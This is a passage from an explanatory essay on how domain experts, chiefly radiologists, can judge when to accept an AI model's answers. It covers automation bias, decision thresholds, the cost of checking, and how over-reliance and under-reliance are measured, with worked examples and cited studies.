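# How far domain experts should rely on AI answers, and how to design and test the tools that help them judge

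## Trust, reliance and the expert's position

Doctors, lawyers, engineers and mathematicians now use AI models that answer questions in their fields. The answers are often right but sometimes wrong, so experts have to decide case by case which ones to accept. Research on that decision grew out of work on autopilots and factory control rooms, and most of the controlled evidence about experts comes from medicine. Here, an expert is someone with professional knowledge of the task, though not necessarily of AI, and advice is a model's answer or recommendation, which the expert may accept, change or reject.

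A radiologist reading a CT scan of the head sees a small bright spot and judges it to be a harmless calcium deposit. The hospital's model then marks the same spot as a bleed. She must weigh the two conflicting readings, along with whatever else she knows about the patient, and decide. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor setting, in which an advisor makes a suggestion and a judge decides what to do with it. Researchers first used it to study how people take advice from other people and later gave the advisor's role to AI (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*).

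The radiologist's trust is her attitude to the model, meaning how far she expects it to be right or helpful when the outcome is uncertain. Her reliance is whether she acts on its advice. There are four possible outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and she can follow it or reject it.

| | She accepts "bleed" | She keeps "calcium" |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
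| The model is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance, which some authors call calibrated reliance, means both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

The table sorts decisions by how they turn out, which the radiologist can't know at the time, and researchers disagree about how much this matters. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, favour a definition that requires the person to be able to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. On that view, a doctor who accepts everything from a very accurate model gets good results but doesn't show appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying. An earlier review, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), is compatible with a more lenient view. Checking takes time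 and effort, so it can be sensible to rely on an imperfect machine even though some outcomes will be bad. The two views differ most when the model is very good, because checking every answer then looks most wasteful.

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that it can persist in the face of contradictory information. In the 1990s Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, studied it in airline pilots flying computerised cockpits, and divided the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. The radiologist makes an error of commission if she reports a bleed because the model marked one, although the density of the spot fits calcium. She makes an error of omission if the model marks nothing and she therefore misses a bleed that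 she would have found by searching for herself. She can also over-rely on the model without automation bias, if she weighs everything carefully, finds that the evidence favours the model, and is still wrong.

### Why trust and reliance come apart

People don't rely on tools exactly as far as they trust them. Lee and See explain why with a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about a tool shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, so two steps separate it from reliance, and other factors can affect both steps. One is self-confidence. Operators who are sure of themselves and doubt the machine tend to work by hand, while unsure operators tend to hand over control. Another is time, since an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but not have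 the minutes needed to set it up.

So the radiologist may rely on the model even if she distrusts it, perhaps because the hospital requires its use, or because it's the end of a long shift and the list of unread scans is growing. She may also overrule a model she trusts. Suppose it flags a spot as a fresh bleed, but last year's scan shows the same spot at the same size. She can reject the advice without thinking less of the tool, because she has evidence that the model lacked.

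Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 developers in 2025, and the results give some figures for the first of these combinations. Its *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reported that use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 46% of respondents distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it. In The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, daily, weekly and monthly users add up to about 78%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 24% of them were using tools whose accuracy they distrusted. This can be reasonable, because a programmer can test a suggestion by running it, and one that needs repair may still save typing. The gap between trust and use also makes a questionnaire about trust a poor substitute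 for observing what people do, as Raees and Papangelis conclude from the experimental literature.

### Origins in aviation and industrial automation

These distinctions predate current models. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley sorted the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse means over-reliance, and disuse means neglecting a machine that would have helped. Abuse is a failing of designers and managers, who automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator, which encourages both misuse and disuse.

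Their account of disuse also applies to medical AI. People often stop heeding a system because of false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the condition being detected is. Suppose 1 scan in 100 contains a bleed, and a model catches 95% of bleeds but wrongly flags 5% of clean scans. In 10,000 scans, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 bleeds and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 clean scans, so only about one flag in six would be correct. A radiologist who learns to dismiss this model's flags is responding to its real tendency to raise false alarms, even though she will sometimes dismiss a bleed.

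Lee and See opened their review with cases of too much and too little trust in automation. Pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day before running aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them. Lee and See recommended that trust match what the machine can do, not only overall but also for each function and as conditions change. For example, a radiologist might trust a model on bleeds but doubt it on fractures, and trust it less when the scanner produces a blurred image.

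They also pointed out that people who distrust a machine don't use it, so they never learn whether it has improved. Small differences in initial trust can then grow until one operator runs everything automatically and a colleague runs everything by hand. This problem is worst for machines that act, such as an automatic pump controller, because an operator working manually can't see what the controller would have done. A model that gives advice is easier to learn about because its users can see the advice even when they don't follow it. A radiologist sees the spot a model has marked whether or not she agrees, but she learns whether the model was right only if someone later tells her what the spot turned out to be.

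### What sets an expert apart

An expert's main advantage over a lay person in judging an AI answer is independent evidence. A radiologist can check the answer against her own reading, earlier scans and a phone call to the referring doctor, while a lay person who asks about a headache has little to check it against. Technology can weaken this advantage if it leaves experts with only the machine's output, because they then have no separate basis for doubting it. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Shoshana Zuboff's study of computerised plants who used to judge the boiler by its sound and the fire by its colour, and who felt uneasy once the new control room had cut off those signs.

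Experts can also check AI answers. A mathematician can work through a proof, and a lawyer can look up a precedent. But they don't always do so. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases invented by a language model, which a search would have exposed. They also describe programmers who accept code with security holes they know enough to spot. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute these lapses largely to lack of time and to the fluent, confident style of the models' wrong answers.

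Legal responsibility also weighs differently on experts who agree with an AI and those who disagree with it. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in hypothetical malpractice suits. In one suit, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the plaintiff when no AI was involved, half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters did when the AI had found it. Where both had missed it, the share siding with the plaintiff fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's all-clear results are wrong.

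A radiologist who goes along with a mistaken all-clear therefore seems safer in court than one who overrules a correct warning. The experiment covered only missed findings, so it gives no figure for a doctor who treats a patient because of a false alarm. *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (Penn State, March 2026) describes a follow-up study by members of the same group with 282 mock jurors. In the case they read, the AI correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist disagreed and missed the bleed. Nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when she had read the scan once, after the flag, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after. She missed the bleed in both versions, so the participants were giving credit for procedure. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that radiologists have reason not to contradict AI because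 "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. The participants read a short written case and did not hear both sides as a jury would, so the direction of the results deserves more weight than the exact percentages.

European law, as written, pushes the other way. *Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, includes the ability to disregard or override an output, and it names automation bias as something overseers should be aware of. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide the systems and deals poorly with design and context as causes of the bias. Fear of a lawsuit would be one such contextual cause, and telling a radiologist about automation bias does not remove that fear.

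Finally, professional habits can mislead experts into trusting too much or too little. Lee and See report a comparison in which pilots relied on automation more than students did, apparently because pilots were used to it. They also describe monitoring experiments in which people doing several jobs at once missed failures of a highly reliable system. Researchers found the same pattern with highly experienced pilots and with infrequent faults, so inexperience and an unrealistic number of faults don't seem to explain it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also trace this complacency to competition for attention between manual and automated tasks. Programmers seem to lean towards suspicion instead. In the Stack Overflow survey, distrust was greater among experienced programmers, and 20% of veterans "highly" distrusted AI. A long career may bring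 familiarity with a tool, confidence in one's own skill, or both.

Less is known about how all this applies to present-day AI than the volume of research suggests. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and 20 of them tested novices.

Expertise is also relative to the task. A family doctor is an expert on chest infections and close to a novice on a rare skin disease, and may see both in one morning. A job title is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can judge a particular piece of advice. Lee and See cite a driving study that offers slight evidence of this effect. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost trust in it and cut back their reliance more than drivers in an unfamiliar one, who had less confidence in their own sense of direction. The family doctor faces a similar difficulty, because she most needs advice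 on the cases where she is least able to notice errors in it.

### What a tool can show beside an answer

A bare answer gives the expert only her own evidence to judge it by. Designers can add to it, and for the radiologist's bright spot they might add any of these:

- a confidence figure, such as "bleed, 80%", which states how likely the answer is to be right
- a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that weighed most in the model's output
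- similar past cases, meaning earlier scans that resemble this one, with their confirmed diagnoses
- a written rationale, which gives reasons for the answer in ordinary sentences
- sources, such as a guideline or a journal article that she can open and read

Heat maps, similar cases and rationales are all explanations, meaning anything a tool shows with an answer to indicate why the model gave it. Researchers are also developing confidence signals for breast screening. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram tool, presented at a Radiological Society of North America conference, that indicates how reliable the AI's reading is. Sensitivity, the share of cancers caught, was 93% when the tool was used, but this figure doesn't show whether radiologists defer less to wrong readings. Any of these additions might also backfire. Ibrahim and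 colleagues note that citations and a structured layout can lend a model authority whether or not the content deserves it, and the lawyers' brief cited six invented cases as sources.

The radiologist still has to decide about the spot, which raises three questions. When is she justified in accepting the model's answer over her own? What should the tool show her, and at what point in her reading? And how could her hospital measure whether she now accepts more of the model's correct advice and less of its wrong advice? An increase in her trust, or in how often she agrees with the model, would not be enough to show this.

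## When an expert should accept a model's answer

Suppose the hospital has tested the radiologist's model and found it right on 80% of scans. That average includes many easy scans that she and the model both read correctly, and none of those are among the scans on which they disagree. When they disagree, she therefore needs to judge the chance that the model is right given everything she can see, including her own different reading. If there are only two possible answers and the two possible mistakes are equally bad, she should accept the model's answer when that chance is above one half.

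Imagine 100 scans, each showing either a bleed or a calcium deposit, which she and the model read separately.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Radiologist wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

She gets 70 of the 100 scans right on her own and would get 80 right by always following the model. Both are wrong on ten scans, so she can get at most 90 right by choosing between the two answers. They disagree on 30 scans, and the model is right on 20 of those, or two thirds. They agree on the other 70, and their shared answer is right on 60 of those, or 86%.

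When the expert and the model disagree, the model is right two thirds of the time. That is less than its overall accuracy of 80%, but still more than half, so if she knew only that they disagreed, she would do best to accept its answer every time. To be right more than 80% of the time, she has to identify the disagreements in which she is more likely to be right than the model.

Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements concern routine scans, and the model is right on 17 of them. The other 10 concern complex scans, perhaps from patients who have had brain surgery, and the model is right on only 3. If the radiologist follows the model in the routine disagreements and keeps her own answer in the complex ones, she is right on 60 + 17 + 7 = 84 scans. She can do this without knowing which individual answers are wrong, as long as she notices a feature that separates the cases where the model is usually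 right from those where it is usually wrong. Ten cases are weak evidence for such a rule, though, because a radiologist with only a 50% chance of being right in each complex disagreement would still be right in seven or more out of ten about one time in six.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) reanalysed seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. In one study, 21 medical professionals read heart traces with a simulated AI. Across 840 decisions, the AI was right and the clinician's first answer wrong in 173, and the reverse was true in 83, so the AI was right in 68% of disagreements. When clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right 71 times and wrong 102 times. Their final accuracy was 66%. The AI alone scored 70%, and choosing the right answer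 whenever either had it would have scored 80%. In another study, endoscopists judged video clips of bowel lesions with a real AI tool that was slightly less accurate than they were. The tool was right in only 42% of disagreements, so always accepting its answer would have been a mistake.

The split between routine and complex cases also appears in intensive care. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, compared a model's treatment recommendations with clinicians' decisions for 6,928 patients. They estimated that following the model would have produced better results overall. Among patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems, the model's advantage fell significantly, and the estimate leaned towards the clinicians' decisions. There was no such fall among patients who were simply more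 severely ill. Doctors would therefore have been wrong to distrust the model because of severity alone.

Some evidence against a model's answer is too weak to justify rejecting it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice dermatology questions, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources. Among cases where only the physician or only the model was right, the model was right in 121 of 144 (84%) when the physician judged that a source supported its answer, and in 50 of 75 (67%) when the physician did not. The model was less reliable in these cases without judged support, but it was still right twice as often as the physician.

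### Independent and shared errors

A hospital may know how accurate its model and its radiologists are without having a table of their joint results. It can estimate the chance that the model is right in a disagreement if it assumes that their errors are independent, meaning that the model is no likelier to fail on the scans she gets wrong than on the others. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *h* the expert's. The chance that only the model is right is then *a*(1 − *h*), and the chance that only the expert is right is *h*(1 − *a*). With two options, these cases make up all the disagreements, so

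P(model right, given disagreement) = *a*(1 − *h*) / [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

If a model is right 80% of the time, a radiologist is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, then when exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the model is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. If they were equally accurate, this chance would be one half, whether both were right 60% of the time or 99%. In the radiologist's case, both are wrong 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time, so choosing between their answers can be right at most 94% of the time.

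The table has ten scans on which both are wrong, four more than expected if their errors were independent. These extra shared errors lower the ceiling from 94 to 90, because choosing between two identical wrong answers can't help. They also make agreement less reassuring, since an agreed answer is right 86% of the time in the table, compared with 90% if errors were independent. And they strengthen the case for following the model in a disagreement, because each extra shared error means one fewer case where the radiologist alone is right. If she had made all 20 of the model's errors, she would never be right when the model was wrong, and the ceiling would be the model's own score of 80.

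Shared errors seem to be common, because some cases mislead both people and models. In the endoscopy study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctor and tool were both wrong in 13% of decisions, about twice the rate expected from their accuracies if their errors were independent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tendency across ten collections of decisions, some by doctors and some by lay people. When one person had correctly disagreed with a model, a second person who had not seen the model's answer gave the same wrong answer as the model 53% of the time.

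Experts can also pass their own errors to a model. A doctor who types in a suspected diagnosis may get that suspicion back. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians' input steers AI toward both accurate and harmful recommendations. If the doctor then treats the reply as a second opinion, she counts the same evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect and gives a formula for the resulting loss, which is zero only when the expert's and the model's information don't overlap.

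Even a well-calibrated confidence figure doesn't replace the joint table. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, and 90 are right. The radiologist disagrees with 15 of them, including 8 of the 10 errors. The model is then right in only 7 of the 15 disagreements, although its 90% is accurate over the whole hundred. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. Any fixed rule that turns the calibrated probabilities of two or more parties into a yes-or-no answer will in some situations do worse than the least accurate of them, unless it practically always follows the same party. The exception is when a party is completely certain, since a calibrated party who is certain is always right. The theorem doesn't rule out good combinations, but it does mean that finding them takes either independent errors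 or some record of who tends to be right when the answers differ.

### Stakes and the cost of checking

The threshold of one half applies only when both mistakes are equally bad. If missing a bleed is five times as bad as raising a false alarm, the radiologist should act on a possible bleed whenever its probability is above one sixth, because at one sixth, five times the chance of a bleed equals the chance of no bleed. When the model marks a bleed on one of the complex scans and she sees calcium, the model is right only 30% of the time. That is still well above one sixth, so she should order a follow-up scan even though she is probably right about the calcium.

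The stakes also determine whether an expert's opinion is worth having. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that an expert's extra knowledge has value only if it could move the probability across the threshold for action. It illustrates this with five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and an image classifier. When false alarms and misses were treated as equally bad, the readings that most improved the model's predictions also tended to be worth most for the decision (an average correlation of 0.48). When false alarms were treated as five times as bad as misses, the radiologist's reading had no estimated value in, on average, 97% of the cases where she and the model disagreed most sharply, because nothing she was likely to report would have justified a different action. The study took the majority view of the other four radiologists as the correct answer,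 so a radiologist who was right when most of the others were wrong was counted as wrong.

She can also check before deciding, for example by looking up an earlier scan. A check is worth making when

(chance of error) × (chance that checking finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking

If an answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check would find an error 80% of the time, and finding it would save 500 minutes of later work, the check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40 minutes of the expert's time. She should use the chance of error for the kind of case she is facing. In the table, the model is wrong in a third of its disagreements with her, which would justify a check of up to 133 minutes. When they agree, the answer is still wrong one time in seven, which would justify up to 57 minutes, though she may be less likely to spot a mistake she has just made herself.

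An expert can also check an answer for a limited time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error falls steadily with time. Suppose an error takes a radiologist five minutes to find on average, and finding it saves 500 minutes. She should stop once the chance of a remaining error is down to 1%, because further checking would take more time than it saves on average. That takes about 11.5 minutes if the chance of error starts at 10%, and 3.5 minutes if it starts at 2%. A more accurate model therefore saves her time, but she lets through just as many errors until the model's error rate falls below 1%, when she can stop checking its answers.

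In the same calculation, the expert loses more by trusting the model too much than by trusting it too little. If she thinks a 10% error rate is 1%, she doesn't check, and loses an average of 33.5 minutes per case, including the later damage. If she believes that every answer is wrong, she checks for 23 minutes and loses only 7. Lijo tested the theory only on AI reviewers, which mostly checked either everything or nothing, so it can guide experts but isn't evidence of how they behave.

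The simple rule leaves out several things, most importantly that a check can wrongly reject a right answer. If 90% of answers are right, 5% of those fail the check, and each false rejection takes 200 minutes to sort out, the value of checking drops by 0.9 × 0.05 × 200 = 9 minutes, and the limit falls from 40 minutes to 31. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) includes the harm from false rejections in a threshold for changing an answer. If one answer in ten is wrong and both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an expert should change an answer only on evidence that is at least nine times as likely to appear when the answer is wrong as when it is right. If a missed error does two and a half times as much harm as a false rejection, the threshold falls to 3.6 times.

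The chance of finding an error also depends on whether the check has the same weaknesses as the model. Asking a second AI model is quick, but the two may fail together. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found that errors on a set of safety-related questions had a correlation of 0.60 between two leading models, and 0.41 between a model and a panel of lay raters. The figure for experts could be different. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) works out how to use a limited number of checks when the checker can fail too. The checks should go where they are expected to remove the most error, which may not be where error is most likely.

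Some answers are also much quicker to check than others. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, contrasts extracting figures from documents with work that rests on judgement. Comparing an extracted figure with its source takes a reviewer much less time than finding the figure, so the tool saves time even if someone reviews every output. It saves almost no time when reviewing a judgement takes nearly as long as making it.

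### When the model is the better judge

Models now outperform experts on some tasks, and the table illustrates a simple argument for deferring to them on those tasks. When the radiologist and the model disagree, the model is right twice as often as she is. If she keeps her own answer in a random half of these cases, she scores 75, which is better than her own 70 but worse than the model's 80. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, proved that someone who can't tell right advice from wrong can't expect to beat the model by overriding it. As models improve, there are also fewer errors for an expert to correct. If a model is right 95% of the time, an expert who overrides more than 10% of its answers will be less accurate than the model, even if she catches all its errors.

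The evidence on actual overrides mostly supports this argument. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), found that when the AI was more accurate than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone. When the person was more accurate, the combination beat the person alone by a similar amount. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, average diagnostic accuracy was 75% for clinicians with traditional resources, 82% to 85% for clinicians with an AI and 90% for the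 AI alone, though the difference between clinicians with the AI and the AI alone was not statistically significant.

Philosophers disagree about what an expert should do with her own reasons when a better judge is available. Preemptionists hold that the better judge's verdict should replace her reasons, because mixing in weaker evidence only dilutes it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) rejects this view for AI and argues that the expert should give the model's verdict great weight but add it to her other evidence. In practice, this is still close to deference. She follows a model with an established advantage unless the question lies outside the field in which it was tested, there are signs of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or she has evidence that the model probably didn't consider.

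Two of these exceptions rest on facts about models that their average accuracy doesn't show. First, a model's errors are unevenly spread, so it can be better than an expert overall but worse on a particular case. Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex sepsis cases. Without advice, the physicians chose the best treatment 47% of the time, whereas always following the model's recommendation would have been right 32% of the time. Second, experts have information that the model lacks. In the psychologist Paul Meehl's classic example, a formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg. The observer should obviously overrule the formula, but people also see such exceptions where there are none. Campagner and colleagues proved that, if an expert never changes an answer on which she and a more accurate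 model agree, the two together beat the model only when more than half of her overrides are right. The AI was more accurate than the clinicians in four of their seven studies, and the clinicians fell short of this threshold in all four.

A radiologist therefore needs a specific reason to overrule a model with a better record than hers, such as last year's scan or a type of case on which the model is known to fail. Feeling sure of her reading is not enough, since she may have felt just as sure on many of the 20 scans that she got wrong and the model got right. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm show that some people override well, but a judge can't tell whether she is one of them without a record of how her overrides turned out.

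Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held to account. That is a good reason for her to examine the case and understand the decision she signs, but it doesn't make her more likely to be right when she disagrees with the model. She also needs to maintain her skill. A radiologist who always defers may lose the ability to notice the model's errors, which is the main benefit of having her there. But she can practise by reading scans before she sees the model's answer, without overruling better answers.

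*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a way to test whether radiologists are keeping the skill. The hospital would give them new cases, some containing errors, for which the correct answers had been independently confirmed. It would then compare how well they detect the errors with and without their usual assistance. It would have to count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise a radiologist who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

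## Measuring whether experts rely on a model appropriately

Suppose the radiologist reads the 100 scans on her own, then sees the model's answer to each one and gives a final answer. She keeps her first answer whenever the model agrees with it, including on the 10 scans where both are wrong. On the 20 scans where only the model is right, she switches to its answer 15 times. On the 10 where only she is right, she keeps her answer 4 times and switches to the model's wrong answer 6 times. Researchers have at least a dozen ways to score behaviour like this, and she can look careful or gullible depending on which one they use.

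### Trust questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask the expert how much she trusts the model. A typical questionnaire has her rate statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" from 1 to 7, then averages the ratings. The average may help predict whether she will open the tool at all, but it doesn't show what she does with particular answers.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a model. Half of them also saw highlighted the words that most influenced the model's output. When the model was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, people who saw the highlighted words switched 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The two groups still reported almost identical trust, 4.4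 and 4.45 out of 7.

Ratings may also misstate how much people trust a model. Esposito et al. mention the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. A radiologist who has just seen the model make a glaring mistake may rate it lower than she would have an hour earlier. Questionnaires are also hard to repeat often enough to follow trust over time. Esposito et al. propose inferring trust from reliance instead, but then a radiologist whose hospital makes her use a tool she distrusts would count as trusting it.

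### Agreement, switching and final accuracy

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's. The radiologist's is 91%, because she agreed with the model on 70 scans from the start and then switched to its answer on 21 more. Most of this agreement therefore didn't come from the model's advice. The rate also counts agreement with the model's wrong answers the same as agreement with its right ones. With a 91% agreement rate, her final accuracy could be anywhere from 71% to 89%, depending on which 21 of the 30 disagreements she switches in.

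The switch rate covers only the scans on which she and the model initially disagreed. She switched to the model's answer on 21 of those 30 scans, or 70%. This measures the model's effect on her more closely, but it doesn't distinguish the 15 corrections from the 6 new mistakes.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

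If the radiologist estimates the volume of a bleed at 20 ml, the model puts it at 30 ml and she settles on 25 ml, the weight is 5/10 = 0.5. Zero means that she ignored the advice, and one means that she adopted it completely. The formula doesn't include the true volume, so her score is the same even if that volume is 18 ml and she would have done better to ignore the model. An average of 0.5 could come from radiologists who all move halfway to the model's estimate or from a group in which half adopt it and half ignore it. A common version takes the absolute value of both differences, so a radiologist who reacts against the advice by dropping to 15 ml also scores 0.5. For yes-or-no answers the weight can only be zero or one, so its average is the switch rate.

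Final accuracy is the figure that matters most to patients, and 16 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed report it. The radiologist's is 60 + 15 + 4 = 79%, up from 70% on her own and just below the model's 80%. But different mistakes can produce the same accuracy. Suppose a colleague gives the same first answers and keeps his answer on all 10 scans where only he is right, but switches on only 9 of the 20 where only the model is right. He also scores 60 + 9 + 10 = 79%. She accepts too much bad advice and he rejects too much good advice, so they need different training, but a hospital couldn't tell that from their accuracy alone.

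### Over-reliance, under-reliance and the choice of denominator

Two papers could report very different over-reliance rates for identical behaviour, because published measures divide by different totals. The radiologist's final answer repeats the model's error on 16 of the 20 scans where the model is wrong, which gives 80%. On ten of those scans, she had already made the same mistake before seeing the model's answer. If a researcher counts only the ten where her first answer was right, she over-relies on 6, or 60%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis give divides the same 6 scans by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 20%. The corresponding under-reliance rates are 6%, 25% and 17%. Mikhaylova, Turchi and Malizia (2026), in *How Do We Measure Over-Reliance?*, rewrote the existing measures as probabilities and calculated them all on one synthetic dataset so that researchers can compare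 them.

The 80% fairly describes what share of the model's errors get past her, whatever their origin. The 60% measures only the harm done by the advice. The 20% is hard to interpret because it falls when the model is right in more of the disagreements, even if she is just as easily misled.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that avoid this problem:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

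relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

The radiologist scores 15/20 = 0.75 on the first measure and 4/10 = 0.40 on the second. Her colleague scores 0.45 and 1.00, so they differ on both measures in a way that their accuracy didn't show. Neither measure means much alone, because someone who always accepts the model's answer scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never accepts it scores 0 and 1.

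Adding the two scores also gives a quick test of whether a person can tell good advice from bad. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements can expect a relative AI reliance of 0.70 and a relative self-reliance of 0.30, and random switching at any other rate also gives scores that add up to 1 on average. The radiologist's scores add up to 1.15, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. But with only 30 disagreements, a person who switched in 21 of them at random would get a total at least that high about one time in three.

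The same sum casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation of the hotel reviews. Participants who saw no highlighted words had a relative self-reliance of 0.72, which the researchers treat as evidence that these participants could recognise wrong advice. But their relative AI reliance was 0.30, so the sum was barely above 1. They adopted the model's answer 30% of the time when it was right and 28% when it was wrong. A general reluctance to switch would explain the 0.72 just as well. With highlighted words the figures were 39% and 31%, so those participants may have been slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

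Both measures leave out every case where the person and the model agree from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these cases because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps an answer the model also gave is relying on the model or on herself. For the radiologist, this removes 70 of the 100 scans, including the ten that both she and the model got wrong, even though those errors harm patients as much as any others.

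### Three views of the same cases

Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions behind these scores into three views. The table applies their labels to the radiologist's scans.

| First answer | Model | Final answer | Scans | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 60 | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |
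| wrong | right | right | 15 | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial over-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | 5 | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | 4 | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | 6 | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental over-reliance |
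| wrong | wrong | wrong | 10 | over-reliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |

The traditional view compares the final answer with the model's advice. It doesn't need the person's first answer, so it suits tools that show their output at once, and it counts every model error that remains in the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view measures how well the person chooses when their first answer and the model's differ. The dominance view measures how the model changed the person's answers, for better or worse. In the radiologist's case, the model changed 21 answers, 15 for the better and 6 for the worse. The dominance view's terms can mislead, because "beneficial over-reliance" means correcting a mistake by accepting right advice, which the other two views count as a success.

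Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. Raees and Papangelis want the field to agree on a common framework. Researchers could make results comparable sooner by publishing the counts in the fourth column, because anyone can use them to calculate all the scores described so far except those for trust and numerical answers. The counts would also be more useful if they came from professionals, since nearly all the studies tested novices. The tasks included spotting fake reviews, approving loans and planning trips, and none of the listed tasks came from engineering or programming.

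### Relying too much and choosing the wrong cases

The radiologist scored 79% and the model 80%, which suggests that she should have relied on it more. But when they disagreed, she made 6 mistakes by accepting the model's answer and only 5 by rejecting it, which suggests that she should have relied on it less. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds this apparent contradiction in published experiments and resolves it by distinguishing between how often people accept advice and which advice they accept.

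Their method compares four scores. The baseline is the better of always following the model and always following oneself, here 80. The benchmark is the best score that anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers, here 90, which requires accepting the model's answer in exactly 20 of the 30 disagreements. The radiologist accepted it in 21. A person who had to accept 21 but chose them perfectly would take all 20 right answers and one wrong one, and score 89. The fourth score is the radiologist's own 79. Two losses follow, both as a fraction of the ten points between baseline and benchmark:

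reliance loss = (90 − 89) / 10 = 0.1

discrimination loss = (89 − 79) / 10 = 1.0

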